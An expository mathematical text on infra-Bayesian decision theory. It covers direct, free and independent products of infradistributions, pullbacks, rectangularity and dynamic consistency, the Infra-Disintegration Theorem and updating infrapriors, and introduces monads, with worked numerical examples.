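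The learner doesn't use transition kernels, because it deals only with stateless problems, in which the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next. One example is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. Another is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars.

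Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the best policy's expected reward and the reward the agent actually gets. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and it chose the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. These are experimental results for small problems, and extending the program to infra-MDPs would require it to plan through changing states as well.

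## Direct and free products

In an infra-MDP, each step depends on the state before it. But an agent often has two beliefs with no stated link, such as one about tomorrow's weather and one about an election abroad, and needs a joint belief about both. If the beliefs are probability distributions and the agent thinks the outcomes are independent, it multiplies them. Under Knightian uncertainty, multiplication has several counterparts, which can give the same bet very different values.

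### The direct product

The simplest counterpart is a semidirect product whose kernel ignores its input. Given infradistributions h₁ over X and h₂ over Y, the direct product uses h₂ as the belief about y for every x:

(h₁×h₂)(f) = h₁( x ↦ h₂( y ↦ f(x, y) ) ).

A constant kernel meets the three conditions on an infrakernel, so the direct product always exists. For two probability distributions, it is their ordinary product.

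The direct product is associative. With a third belief h₃ over Z, both (h₁×h₂)×h₃ and h₁×(h₂×h₃) give f the value

h₁( x ↦ h₂( y ↦ h₃( z ↦ f(x, y, z) ) ) ).

If h₁ and h₂ are C-additive, the direct product also has them as its marginals. As with any semidirect product, recovering h₁ depends on the second step, here h₂, being C-additive. Recovering h₂ depends on h₁ being C-additive, because a payoff f that depends only on y has the same inner value h₂(f) for every x, and h₁ must leave that constant unchanged. For example, let X have a single point and let h₁(c) = min(2c, 1), as in the earlier example of a failed projection. If h₂ is a fair coin, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 1/2 under h₂ but 1 under h₁×h₂.

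The direct product depends on the order of its factors, unlike the ordinary product. Suppose an agent has a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, and a bit about which it knows nothing. The agent wins 1 if the coin and the bit match.

If the coin comes first, the adversary sees the result and sets the bit to the opposite value, so the agent never wins and the bet is worth 0. If the bit comes first, the coin matches it with probability 1/2 whichever value the adversary picks, so the bet is worth 1/2.

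In set form, the product with the coin first contains every joint distribution in which the coin is fair. One of these puts probability 1/2 on heads with 0 and 1/2 on tails with 1, so a match is impossible. The product with the bit first contains only the joint distributions in which the coin is fair whatever the bit is.

The right order depends on how the bit is chosen. The bit comes first if someone seals it in an envelope before the toss, but the coin comes first if someone may write the bit down after watching the toss. The order affects what the agent should pay for the bet. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2014) treats the worst-case expectation of a gamble as the highest price below which an agent is willing to buy it. The agent would therefore pay anything up to 1/2 if the bit was sealed before the toss, and nothing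 if it could be written afterwards.

### Independence in one direction

The direct product still expresses a kind of independence, because the adversary has the same options for y whatever x is. Only its choice among them can depend on x.

In the earlier example of two coin flips, the adversary makes a fresh choice of the chance of heads, between 0.4 and 0.6, at each flip. An agent that sees the first flip still believes that the second has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, but seeing only the second flip can change its belief about the first. If the adversary sets the chance of heads to 0.6 on the first flip, then to 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, the second flip lands heads with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Given heads on the second flip, the first was heads with probability 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. The opposite choices give 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. Seeing heads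 on the second flip therefore widens the range for the first from 0.4–0.6 to 0.31–0.69.

Researchers on imprecise probability call this one-way relation epistemic irrelevance. The first flip is irrelevant to the second, but not vice versa. For crisp beliefs, the direct product contains every joint distribution whose marginal on X is in H₁ and whose conditional distribution over Y given each x is in H₂. It is therefore the least informative joint belief that has the right marginals and makes the first variable irrelevant to the second.

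### Pulling a belief back along a map

If an agent does not want to assume even one-way irrelevance, its joint belief should contain everything compatible with the two marginals. Kosoy and Appel build this belief using the pullback and intersection operations.

A pushforward turns a belief about inputs into a belief about outputs, and a pullback does the reverse. In the cricket example, the weather is dry, drizzly or stormy, and only a storm cancels the match. If an agent knows only that the chance of cancellation is between 0.2 and 0.3, it can infer the same range for the chance of a storm, but nothing about how the remaining probability divides between dry weather and drizzle.

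In general, let g be a continuous map from X to Y and let h be an infradistribution over Y. The pullback g⁻¹(h) is the infradistribution over X with

g⁻¹(h)(f) = sup { h(f′) : f′∘g ≤ f }.

Here f′ ranges over payoffs on the outputs that, at each output, are no greater than f at any input leading to it. For example, let f be the earnings of an umbrella seller who makes 2 in dry weather, 6 in drizzle and 9 in a storm. The best f′ is then 2 if the match goes ahead and 9 if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4 if the chance of cancellation is 0.2, and 4.1 if the chance is 0.3. The pullback assigns f the lower of the two, 3.4. On an infinite space, the lowest value of f among the inputs that lead to y may jump as y changes, so the formula uses continuous payoffs to approximate it from below.

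The pullback requires two conditions:

- The image of g is a support of h, so payoffs that agree on every output g can produce have the same value under h. If the agent thought the match might be moved to another ground, which no weather in the model leads to, no belief about the weather could account for its belief about the match.
- The map g is proper, which means that the inputs leading into any compact set of outputs form a compact set. If g sent the whole real line to one point, the pullback would be complete ignorance about a real number, which is not an infradistribution.

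Kosoy and Appel give five descriptions of the pullback and prove them equivalent. In set form it is a preimage, consisting of all a-measures over X that the pushforward sends into H:

g⁻¹(H) = { (m, b) : (g∗m, b) in H }.

It is also the lowest infradistribution over X that pushes forward to h, and therefore the least informative. If h′ is any infradistribution over X that pushes forward to h, then h′(f′∘g) = h(f′) for every payoff f′ on Y. Whenever f′∘g ≤ f, monotonicity gives h′(f) ≥ h(f′), so h′(f) is at least the supremum in the formula.

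The hardest part of proving that the pullback is an infradistribution is showing that, for any ε, some compact set of inputs determines it up to ε. Let C be a compact set of outputs that determines h up to ε. Because g is proper, the inputs it maps into C also form a compact set. Suppose two payoffs on X agree on that set and are at most d apart elsewhere. Kosoy and Appel take a payoff f′ on the outputs that is nearly optimal for the first payoff and lower it outside C, by at most d, until it fits under the second. Michael's selection theorem ensures that they can keep it continuous. The value under h falls by at most εd, so the two payoffs have nearly the same value under the pullback.

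Pulling h back along g and then pushing it forward returns h. Pushing forward first and then pulling back can lose information. In the cricket example, one forecast gave dry weather, drizzle and storms probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gave them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The umbrella business has expected values of 4.6 and 4.5 under these forecasts, so it is worth 4.5, the smaller of the two. Pushing the forecasts forward to the match and pulling the result back keeps only the range of probabilities for storms, and the value drops to 3.4.

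### Intersecting beliefs

A union of two beliefs lets the adversary choose a-measures from either set, whereas an intersection restricts it to a-measures that belong to both. Suppose one reliable source reports that the chance of drizzle is at most 0.2, and another reports that the chance of a storm is at most 0.1. Neither report alone guarantees any chance of dry weather, because the first allows a storm with probability 1 and the second allows drizzle with probability 1. Together they guarantee that the chance of dry weather is at least 0.7.

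A bet that pays 1 in dry weather is therefore worth 0 under each report and 0.7 under their intersection. Taking the larger of h₁(f) and h₂(f) would miss this. Kosoy and Appel's formula also combines the guarantees that the two beliefs give to different payoffs:

sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = sup { p h₁(f₁) + (1 − p) h₂(f₂) : p f₁ + (1 − p) f₂ ≤ f },

where p ranges over the numbers from 0 to 1. For the bet on dry weather, let f₁ be −1 in drizzle and 1 otherwise, and let f₂ be −1 in a storm and 1 otherwise. Their average is exactly the bet. The first report guarantees f₁ a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the second guarantees f₂ a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the average of the two is 0.7.

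Both payoffs go below 0. If payoffs were restricted to between 0 and 1, f₁ and f₂ would have to be 0 in drizzle and storms wherever they carry weight, and the formula would give 0. Kosoy and Appel allowed payoffs of any size partly because intersections then behave better.

Two beliefs may have no intersection. For example, if one source is certain of drizzle and another is certain of a storm, no distribution satisfies both. Two crisp beliefs have an intersection if they share at least one distribution. In general, the normalisation conditions require the two sets to share an a-measure with b = 0 and one with λ + b = 1. An infinite family of beliefs has an intersection whenever every finite subfamily does.

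The name "sup" comes from Appel's convention, which ranks a belief higher if it gives higher values and is therefore more informative. Kosoy prefers to rank beliefs by the size of their sets, which reverses the order and makes the intersection an infimum.

### The free product

Kosoy and Appel form the free product h₁∗h₂ by pulling h₁ back along the projection from X×Y to X, pulling h₂ back along the projection to Y, and intersecting the results. An a-measure over X×Y belongs to the free product exactly when its projections to X and Y belong to H₁ and H₂ respectively. For crisp beliefs, the free product is the set of all joint distributions whose marginals are in the two sets.

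A projection is a proper map only if the coordinate it discards comes from a compact space. Otherwise, the individual pullbacks may not exist. The intersection of the pullbacks still satisfies the compactness requirement. If all but ε/2 of the weight on X lies in a compact set C, and all but ε/2 of the weight on Y lies in a compact set D, then all but ε of the joint weight lies in C×D.

The direct product of two fair coins is a single distribution, under which they match with probability 1/2. The free product allows any correlation between the coins, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1. Bets on a match and on a mismatch are therefore both worth 0 under the free product. A bet that at least one coin lands heads is worth 3/4 under the direct product and 1/2 under the free product, where the worst case is that the coins always match.

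For crisp beliefs, the formula for the intersection simplifies to

(h₁∗h₂)(f) = sup { h₁(u) + h₂(v) : u(x) + v(y) ≤ f(x, y) for all x and y }.

An agent can therefore find the guaranteed value of f by choosing a payoff u on X and a payoff v on Y whose sum never exceeds f, valuing each with its own belief, and making the total as large as possible. For the bet on at least one head, let u pay 1 when the first coin lands heads and let v be 0, which gives a total of 1/2. When both beliefs are ordinary distributions, this is the duality formula of optimal transport, which studies the best way to match one distribution to another. If f is a sum of a payoff on X and a payoff on Y, dependence between X and Y doesn't affect its value, and the direct and free products of crisp beliefs give the same result.

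Assuming so little means that observations can make an agent less certain. Before either coin lands, the chance of heads on the second is exactly 1/2. If the agent sees heads on the first and conditions each joint distribution on it, the chance of heads on the second can be anything from 0 to 1.

Since intersecting sets doesn't depend on their order or grouping, the free product is commutative and associative, which makes it a candidate for the monoidal product in a category of infradistributions. But unlike the direct product, it doesn't always exist. A joint measure has the same total weight as each of its projections, so the two beliefs have to agree on some scales and guaranteed payoffs. Kosoy and Appel prove that the free product exists exactly when

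- H₁ and H₂ have minimal points with b = 0 and the same scale λ, and
- H₁ and H₂ have minimal points with the same λ and the same b, where λ + b = 1.

If such a pair of minimal points has probability distributions μ and μ′, the joint a-measure (λ(μ×μ′), b) belongs to the free product and gives it the required normalisation. Two beliefs meet the conditions whenever each is homogeneous or 1-Lipschitz, because each then has a minimal point with λ = 1 and b = 0.

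The belief h₁(c) = min(2c, 1) over a single point has no free product with a fair coin. The coin allows only the scale 1, and at that scale h₁ requires a guaranteed payoff of at least 1/2. Every joint a-measure would therefore have a guaranteed payoff of at least 1/2, so a payoff of 0 would be worth 1/2 instead of the required 0.

When both beliefs are C-additive, the free product has them as its marginals. Otherwise, its marginals can be more informative than the original beliefs. The earlier weather belief has two extreme minimal points, one with weights 0.8 on dry and 0.2 on wet, and one with weight 0.6 on each. The outdoor market, which earns 10 in dry weather and 4 in wet, is worth 8.8 under the first point and 8.4 under the second, so the belief values it at 8.4, the smaller of the two. A free product with an unrelated fair coin rules out every scale other than 1, which leaves only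 the first point and raises the market's value to 8.8.

Kosoy and Appel pair the free product with a coproduct, for an agent that doesn't know which of two situations it is in. The space X+Y contains a separate copy of each point of X and of Y, and

(h₁⊕h₂)(f) = min( h₁(f on X), h₂(f on Y) ).

The coproduct is the union of the two beliefs after each is mapped into the larger space. If an agent will either toss a fair coin and win 1 on heads, or roll a fair die and win 1 on a six, its expected value under the coproduct is 1/6.

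### Independence in both directions

A symmetric assumption lies between the direct product and the free product: learning about either variable does not change the agent's beliefs about the other. De Bock (2018), in *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces*, calls this epistemic independence. One definition considers only learning a variable's exact value, and is conventional because Walley adopted it. De Bock finds it more intuitive to let the agent learn any event about the variable.

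Appel later defined an independent product for crisp beliefs along these lines. It contains the joint distributions in which the distribution of y given any x is in H₂ and the distribution of x given any y is in H₁. Equivalently, it is the intersection of the two direct products, with their coordinates in the same order. For the fair coin and the unknown bit, it contains the distributions in which the coin is fair whatever the bit is, so a bet on a match is worth 1/2.

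The independent product can contain distributions in which the two variables are correlated. For two coins whose chances of heads are between 0.4 and 0.6, one such distribution gives each matching outcome a probability of 0.2 and each mismatch 0.3. Each coin is fair on its own. After either coin lands, the other matches it with probability 0.4, which is within the permitted range. A bet on a match is therefore worth 0.4.

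A stricter definition requires every extreme distribution in the joint set to be an ordinary product. The adversary then has to choose both biases in advance, and choosing 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other makes the bet on a match worth 0.48. An earlier version of De Bock's paper, *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2017), notes that this definition is more familiar but works only for beliefs expressed through probabilities. *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) uses "independent product" for any joint belief that has the given marginals and is consistent with irrelevance in both directions. The joint beliefs that give 0.4 and 0.48 are both independent products in this sense, so the marginals and mutual irrelevance together don't determine a unique joint belief.

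Appel also proved a multiplication rule for the independent product, under which the value of f(x)g(y) is h₁(f)h₂(g). The rule requires non-negative payoffs, a restriction missing from Appel's statement. If f is −1 everywhere and g pays 1 when a coin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 lands heads, the product of the payoffs is worth −0.6, but the product of their values is −0.4. For non-negative payoffs, the direct product of crisp beliefs obeys the same rule in either order, since h₂(f(x)g) = f(x)h₂(g) and the constant h₂(g) then factors out of h₁. The two products therefore assign the same value to these payoffs, although they assign different values to the bet on the coin and the bit.

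For crisp beliefs, the independent product lies inside both direct products, and both direct products lie inside the free product. Each weaker assumption about dependence gives the adversary more options, so it can lower the value of a bet but never raise it. The last two columns give the value of a bet that pays 1 on a match.

| Product | Assumption about dependence | Depends on order? | Two fair coins | Fair coin and unknown bit |
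|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neither result changes the range of beliefs about the other | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Direct | The first result doesn't change the options for the second, but can guide the choice among them | Yes | 1/2 | 0 with the coin first, 1/2 with the bit first |
| Free | None | No | 0 | 0 |

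## When a joint belief can be split into a first step and a kernel

The semidirect product builds a joint belief from a first step and a kernel. With ordinary probabilities, we can also split a joint distribution back into these two parts if X and Y are Polish. Any joint distribution over X×Y is then a product μ⋉k, where μ is its marginal on X and k(x) is the conditional distribution of y given x. Probabilists call this disintegration. For example, if a wet day has probability 0.3 and a wet day with a late train has probability 0.12, then k(wet) must give a late train probability 0.4. The kernel is unique except on a set of inputs that has probability 0 under μ.

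Infradistributions don't always split in this way, and a belief about two fair bits is enough to show it.

### Two fair bits that do not split

Suppose an agent knows that the bits x and y are both fair but knows nothing about how they depend on each other. Its joint belief J is their free product, which contains every joint distribution with fair marginals. In each of these distributions, the outcomes (1,1) and (0,0) have some probability t each, and the outcomes (1,0) and (0,1) have probability 1/2 − t each. The adversary picks t between 0 and 1/2, which gives three bets the following values:

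- A bet on "x = 1 and y = 1" is worth 0, because the adversary can pick t = 0.
- A bet on "x = 0 and y = 1" is worth 0, because the adversary can pick t = 1/2.
- A bet on "y = 1" is worth 1/2 for every t.

Suppose J = h⋉K. A bet on "x = 1" pays a constant 1 inside K(1) and a constant 0 inside K(0). Since K(1) and K(0) are normalised, they assign these constants the values 1 and 0, so the bet has the same value under h as under J, which is 1/2. The same argument gives h("x = 0") = 1/2.

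Let a be the value that K(1) gives to "y = 1". The bet on "x = 1 and y = 1" is then worth a if x is 1 and nothing if x is 0. Since a is between 0 and 1, concavity and h(0) = 0 give

J("x = 1 and y = 1") = h(a · "x = 1") ≥ a h("x = 1") + (1 − a) h(0) = a/2.

The left-hand side is 0, so a = 0. In the same way, the bet on "x = 0 and y = 1" shows that K(0) gives "y = 1" the value 0. The bet on "y = 1" then has value 0 whatever x is, so J("y = 1") = h(0) = 0. But J("y = 1") is 1/2, so no such h and K exist.

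J cannot be split into a first step and a kernel because it links the adversary's replies to different values of x. If the adversary makes y = 1 unlikely when x = 1, it has to make y = 1 likely when x = 0. A semidirect product has no such link, since the adversary can choose its reply to each x separately.

### Rectangular sets

We can make J splittable by adding distributions to it. Any crisp h⋉K that contains J must allow x to be fair. Across J, the conditional probability of y = 1 given x = 1 is 2t, which ranges from 0 to 1, so K(1) must allow every probability of y = 1. The same is true of K(0). The smallest splittable crisp belief that contains J is therefore a fair coin for x followed by total ignorance about y. It contains every joint distribution in which x is fair, so the value of a bet on "y = 1" falls from 1/2 to 0.

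If y comes first, the smallest splittable belief contains every joint distribution in which y is fair. J is the intersection of these two beliefs, although J doesn't split in either order.

Economists who study ambiguity (their term for Knightian uncertainty) call the corresponding condition rectangularity. Epstein and Schneider define it in *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003) for a set of probability distributions and a fixed order in which the agent learns things. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the next observation with conditional distributions after each observation drawn from any members, possibly a different one for each observation. When every x has positive probability under every member, a crisp belief over a finite X×Y is rectangular exactly when it splits into its marginal and its sets of conditional distributions.

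An agent is dynamically consistent if it prefers one plan to another now whenever it will prefer that plan after every possible next observation. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that always maximises worst-case expected utility is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of distributions is rectangular and it updates every member by Bayes' rule. Every such set is contained in a smallest rectangular set, which has the same one-step conditionals. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe this enlargement as adding experts to a group until its opinions form a rectangular set.

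Enlarging the set can discard things the agent knows. Epstein and Schneider illustrate this with Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on "red or green" is worth 1/2 and a bet on "blue or green" is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the second bet. Someone then draws a ball and tells the agent that it isn't green. Updating each distribution by Bayes' rule makes the first bet worth 2/5 and the second worth 1/3, which reverses the preference. Both bets pay 1 if the ball is green, so the agent is not dynamically consistent.

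The smallest rectangular set removes the inconsistency by changing the original preference. The probability that the ball isn't green ranges from 1/2 to 5/6, and the conditional probability of red ranges from 2/5 to 2/3. When these can be combined freely, "red or green" is still worth 1/2, but "blue or green" falls to 1 − 5/6 × 2/3 = 4/9. The enlarged set allows the probability of red to range from 1/5 to 5/9, although the agent knows that it is 1/3.

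Many models avoid this problem because they specify each step directly. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a random walk moves up with a probability between (1 − k)/2 and (1 + k)/2 at every step, so its set of distributions is rectangular. The weather chain is rectangular for the same reason. But the set of all models within a given relative entropy of a reference model, which is common in robust control, is not rectangular. Epstein and Schneider would enlarge it to make it rectangular, arguing that the set an agent uses to evaluate plans need not be the set of models it considers possible.

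### Updating with an off-event payoff

Kosoy and Appel obtain dynamic consistency without enlarging the belief. One of Epstein and Schneider's axioms requires an agent that has made an observation to ignore what it would have received if it had observed something else. Kosoy and Appel's update records what the agent would have received, as the a-measures did in the COPY and REVERSE HEADS example.

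Let L(x) be the probability of the observation at the point x, and let g(x) be the payoff at x if the observation doesn't occur. They call L the likelihood and g the off-event payoff. Combining g with a payoff f for the case in which the observation does occur gives

(f ★ g)(x) = L(x) f(x) + (1 − L(x)) g(x).

The updated belief is

(h | L, g)(f) = ( h(f ★ g) − h(0 ★ g) ) / ( h(1 ★ g) − h(0 ★ g) ).

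The subtraction and division restore the normalisation, so that the constant function 0 has value 0 and the constant function 1 has value 1. If h is an ordinary distribution, g cancels, leaving h(Lf)/h(L), which is Bayes' rule. The denominator therefore plays the role of the probability of the observation, and the update is undefined when the denominator is 0.

In Ellsberg's urn, both bets pay 1 on green, so g = 1. The lowest probability of green is 1/6, so h(0 ★ g) = 1/6, and h(1 ★ g) = 1. After the agent learns that the ball isn't green, the bet on red is worth (1/2 − 1/6)/(5/6) = 2/5 and the bet on blue is worth (2/3 − 1/6)/(5/6) = 3/5, so the agent still prefers blue. The update subtracts the same number from every plan's value and divides by the same positive number, so it can't reverse a preference between plans that agree off the event.

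The updated belief is no longer crisp. One of its extreme a-measures has weights of 2/5 on red and 3/5 on blue, with no guaranteed payoff. The other has weights of 2/5 on red and 1/5 on blue, and a guaranteed payoff of 2/5. This guarantee reflects the greater chance of green under the second distribution.

Composition also explains why the rule can use likelihoods strictly between 0 and 1. The likelihood L defines a Markov kernel that outputs "observed" with probability L(x) and "not observed" otherwise. The semidirect product of h and this kernel assigns the value h(f ★ g) to a payoff of f if observed and g if not. Updating the joint belief on the event "observed" and projecting back to X therefore gives the general rule.

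### The Infra-Disintegration Theorem

An arbitrary joint belief may not split, but Kosoy and Appel proved that updating a belief that already splits gives another one that splits. In the Infra-Disintegration Theorem, the likelihood L and the off-event payoff g may depend on both x and y. Then

(h⋉K | L, g) = h′⋉K′.

The theorem gives formulas for h′ and K′. For each x, let Lₓ and gₓ be the likelihood and off-event payoff as functions of y alone, and define

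- β(x) = K(x)(0 ★ gₓ), the value at x if the agent gets nothing when the observation occurs,
- α(x) = K(x)(1 ★ gₓ) − β(x), the counterpart of the probability of the observation given x,
- K′(x) = (K(x) | Lₓ, gₓ), the old conditional belief after its own update,
- h′(f) = ( h(αf + β) − h(β) ) / ( h(α + β) − h(β) ).

The formula for h′ reverses the rescaling in K′. If f(x) is the value that K′(x) gives to some payoff, then α(x)f(x) + β(x) is the value that the unnormalised kernel K(x) gives to it. The old belief h can then evaluate the result.

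For example, suppose the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the chance that the train is late is between 0.1 and 0.3 in dry weather and between 0.4 and 0.8 in wet weather. A traveller who hasn't seen the weather learns that the train is late, and would have earned 1 if it had been on time. Then β is the worst-case chance that the train is on time, which is 0.7 in dry weather and 0.2 in wet weather. Since α + β = 1, α is 0.3 in dry weather and 0.8 in wet weather.

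Under the old belief, β is worth 0.45, the traveller's value from the pushforward. Now consider a bet that pays 1 if the weather is wet. The function αf + β is 0.7 in dry weather and 1 in wet weather, so its value under h is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. The bet is therefore worth

(0.76 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.56.

The result depends on what the traveller would have earned from a punctual train:

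| Payoff if the train is on time | α (dry, wet) | β (dry, wet) | Bet on wet weather | Bet on dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

α uses the highest chances of lateness when a punctual train is worth 1, because the adversary then prefers the train to be late, and the lowest when a punctual train is worth 0, because the adversary then prefers it to be on time. Updating every joint distribution separately would give lower values, 0.25 for wet weather and 0.11 for dry, because it would let the adversary change its choices after the observation.

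The proof in *LBIT Proofs 5* depends on the identity

α(x) K′(x)(f(x, ·)) + β(x) = K(x)(f(x, ·) ★ gₓ).

When α(x) > 0, this is the definition of K′(x) rearranged. When α(x) = 0, the update at x is undefined, and the proof's argument is that both sides equal β(x) because K(x) assigns the same value to 0 ★ gₓ and 1 ★ gₓ. This argument is correct for nonnegative payoffs, by monotonicity and concavity, but it can fail for losses.

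Suppose, for instance, that rain has probability 0.5, the train is always late in wet weather, and the chance that it is late in dry weather is between 0 and 0.5. The observation is again a late train, and the off-event payoff is 0. Then α(dry) = 0, so h′ gives dry days no weight. But a payoff of −1 on a dry day with a late train is worth 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 before normalisation, and −0.5 after dividing by h(α) = 0.5. The formulas for h′ and K′ therefore hold only if α is positive everywhere or payoffs are never negative.

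### Why the new kernel may have no Lipschitz bound

The updated kernel K′ need not be an infrakernel in the full sense, because K′(x) involves division by α(x), and its Lipschitz constant can grow without limit as α(x) approaches 0. The domain of K′ is the set of x with α(x) > 0, which is open and therefore Polish. On any compact subset of this domain, α has a positive minimum, which is enough to preserve pointwise convergence and the shared almost-supports.

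For example, let x be a whole number n ≥ 2, and let K(n) allow any probability from 1/n to 1/2 for the observation. With an off-event payoff of 0, α(n) = 1/n. A loss of 1 when the observation occurs has value −1/2 before the update and −n/2 after it, so no single Lipschitz constant works for every n.

The joint belief is still well behaved because h′ multiplies the value at n by α(n) = 1/n. The loss at n therefore contributes −1/2 again, before a final division that is the same for every n. Similarly, the integral of an unbounded function can be finite if the function's large values have little weight. The earlier mixtures of infinitely many hypotheses worked for the same reason.

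Ordinary disintegration lets us choose the conditional distributions freely on inputs of probability 0. With infrakernels, we can choose freely at points where α(x) = 0 if X is discrete. If X is not discrete, K′ may behave so erratically near these points that no choice satisfies pointwise convergence.

### Bayes' rule for infrapriors

An infraprior is the pushforward of a crisp belief ζ over hypotheses through the kernel i ↦ Hᵢ. To update the infraprior, Kosoy and Appel write it as the projection of a semidirect product, apply the Infra-Disintegration Theorem, and project again. *LBIT Proofs 6* gives the derivation, which assumes that L and g don't depend on the hypothesis.

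Let Pᵢ be the counterpart of the probability that Hᵢ gives to the observation, and let bᵢ = Hᵢ(0 ★ g). These are α(i) and β(i) in the theorem. If vᵢ is the value of f under Hᵢ after its own update, the updated infraprior gives f the value

( ζ(i ↦ Pᵢvᵢ + bᵢ) − ζ(i ↦ bᵢ) ) / ( ζ(i ↦ Pᵢ + bᵢ) − ζ(i ↦ bᵢ) ).

If ζ is an ordinary probability distribution, its expectations add up and the terms bᵢ cancel. The value becomes

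Σ ζ(i) Pᵢ vᵢ / Σ ζ(i) Pᵢ.

This is the familiar form of Bayes' rule. The agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by the observation's probability under that hypothesis. Under Knightian uncertainty about the weights, the terms bᵢ usually don't cancel, because the adversary may choose different weights for each expectation.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 under hypothesis A and 0.4 under hypothesis B. The agent puts the probability of B between 0.2 and 0.5. The first flip lands heads, and the agent values a bet that pays 1 if the next flip is also heads. If the first flip had been tails, the agent would have received 1.

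For A, P = 0.8, b = 0.2 and v = 0.8, so Pv + b = 0.84. For B, P = 0.4, b = 0.6 and v = 0.4, so Pv + b = 0.76. The lowest weighted average of 0.84 and 0.76 is 0.80, when B has probability 0.5. The lowest weighted average of the two b terms is 0.28, when B has probability 0.2. The bet is therefore worth (0.80 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or about 0.72.

Under an ordinary prior, the bet would be worth 0.76 if B had probability 0.2, and 0.67 if B had probability 0.5. The infraprior's value is above 0.67 because, with B at 0.5, the agent could have expected 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 from a first flip of tails instead of 0.28. The update counts the extra 0.12 as a guaranteed payoff, which becomes 0.12/0.72, or about 0.17, after rescaling. If tails had paid nothing, the bet would be worth 0.67 under the infraprior.

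### Conditions for splitting

When Kosoy and Appel published the Infra-Disintegration Theorem, Kosoy had conditions under which an arbitrary joint belief splits, but they left these to a later post. For C-additive beliefs on finite spaces, a condition follows from the way guaranteed payoffs add up in a semidirect product. Let c(μ) be the smallest guaranteed payoff that a belief pairs with the distribution μ, or infinity if μ doesn't occur in it. A joint belief splits into C-additive steps exactly when its c has the form

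c(μ⋉k) = c₀(μ) + Σ μ(x) cₓ(k(x)),

where c₀ belongs to the first step and cₓ to the kernel's output at x. For crisp beliefs, every c is either 0 or infinity, and the condition reduces to rectangularity.

Economists call preferences of this C-additive form variational. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) study agents that consume in every period and value plans recursively, one step at a time. They show that, under a standard monotonicity assumption, adding a constant amount of utility can't change such an agent's attitude to ambiguity, which corresponds to C-additivity. If the agent is also averse to uncertainty, in the sense that its preferences are convex, then those preferences must be recursive variational preferences. Their condition, "generalized rectangularity", extends the rectangularity condition for sets of distributions.

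In later work, Kosoy and Appel require a joint belief to split when its first coordinate is the agent's policy. *Proofs Theorems 2 3* considers a joint belief D that splits into total ignorance about the policy and a kernel that sends each policy to D updated on that policy. Any such D induces a belief function.

The fair coin and the unknown bit show what such a condition excludes. Here the bit takes the place of the policy, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the off-event payoff is 1. Updating on either value of the bit leaves the coin fair, whether someone seals the bit before the toss or writes it down afterwards. Total ignorance about the bit followed by a fair coin makes a bet on a match worth 1/2. This is correct for the sealed bit, which meets the condition. For the bit written down after the toss, the bet is worth 0, so that joint belief fails the condition even though it has the same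 updates as the sealed bit.

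## The infradistribution monad and its Kleisli category

An agent with an infraprior has a belief about which hypothesis is right, and each hypothesis is itself a belief. To value a payoff, the agent merges the two levels into one. The pushforward also merges two levels when it combines a belief about the weather with a kernel that assigns a belief about the train to each kind of weather. A monad is a construction that supports this merging and obeys a few laws, which ensure that an agent composing many uncertain steps gets the same result however it groups them.

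### Functors, monads and Kleisli categories

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z compose to an arrow from X to Z. Composition is associative, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Sets and functions form a category, and so do Polish spaces and continuous maps.

A functor T from a category to itself sends each object X to an object TX and each arrow g from X to Y to an arrow Tg from TX to TY. It must preserve identities and composition. Pushforwards do this, so taking TX to be □X and Tg to be the pushforward g∗ gives a functor.

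A monad is a functor with two additional rules. The unit η sends each point x to the belief that is certain of x. The flattening rule sends each belief about beliefs, which is a point of TTX, to a belief in TX. Both rules have to commute with relabelling the outcomes, and they have to satisfy three laws:

- Certainty about a belief t flattens to t.
- Replacing each outcome in t by certainty about that outcome, and then flattening, gives back t.
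- When beliefs are nested three deep, flattening the outer two levels first gives the same result as flattening the inner two first.

Two familiar monads treat a belief as a set of possible outcomes and as a probability distribution.

| | Nonempty sets | Probability distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about x | the set {x} | probability 1 on x |
| Flattening | union | weighted average |
| Arrow from X to Y in the Kleisli category | a relation that allows at least one output for each input | a Markov kernel |

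For example, suppose one witness says the weather was dry or drizzly, another says it was drizzly or stormy, and either could be right. Flattening gives the set of all three kinds of weather. Now suppose there are two forecasts for rain, one of 0.2 that is right with probability 0.75 and one of 0.5 that is right with probability 0.25. Flattening gives a chance of rain of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.275.

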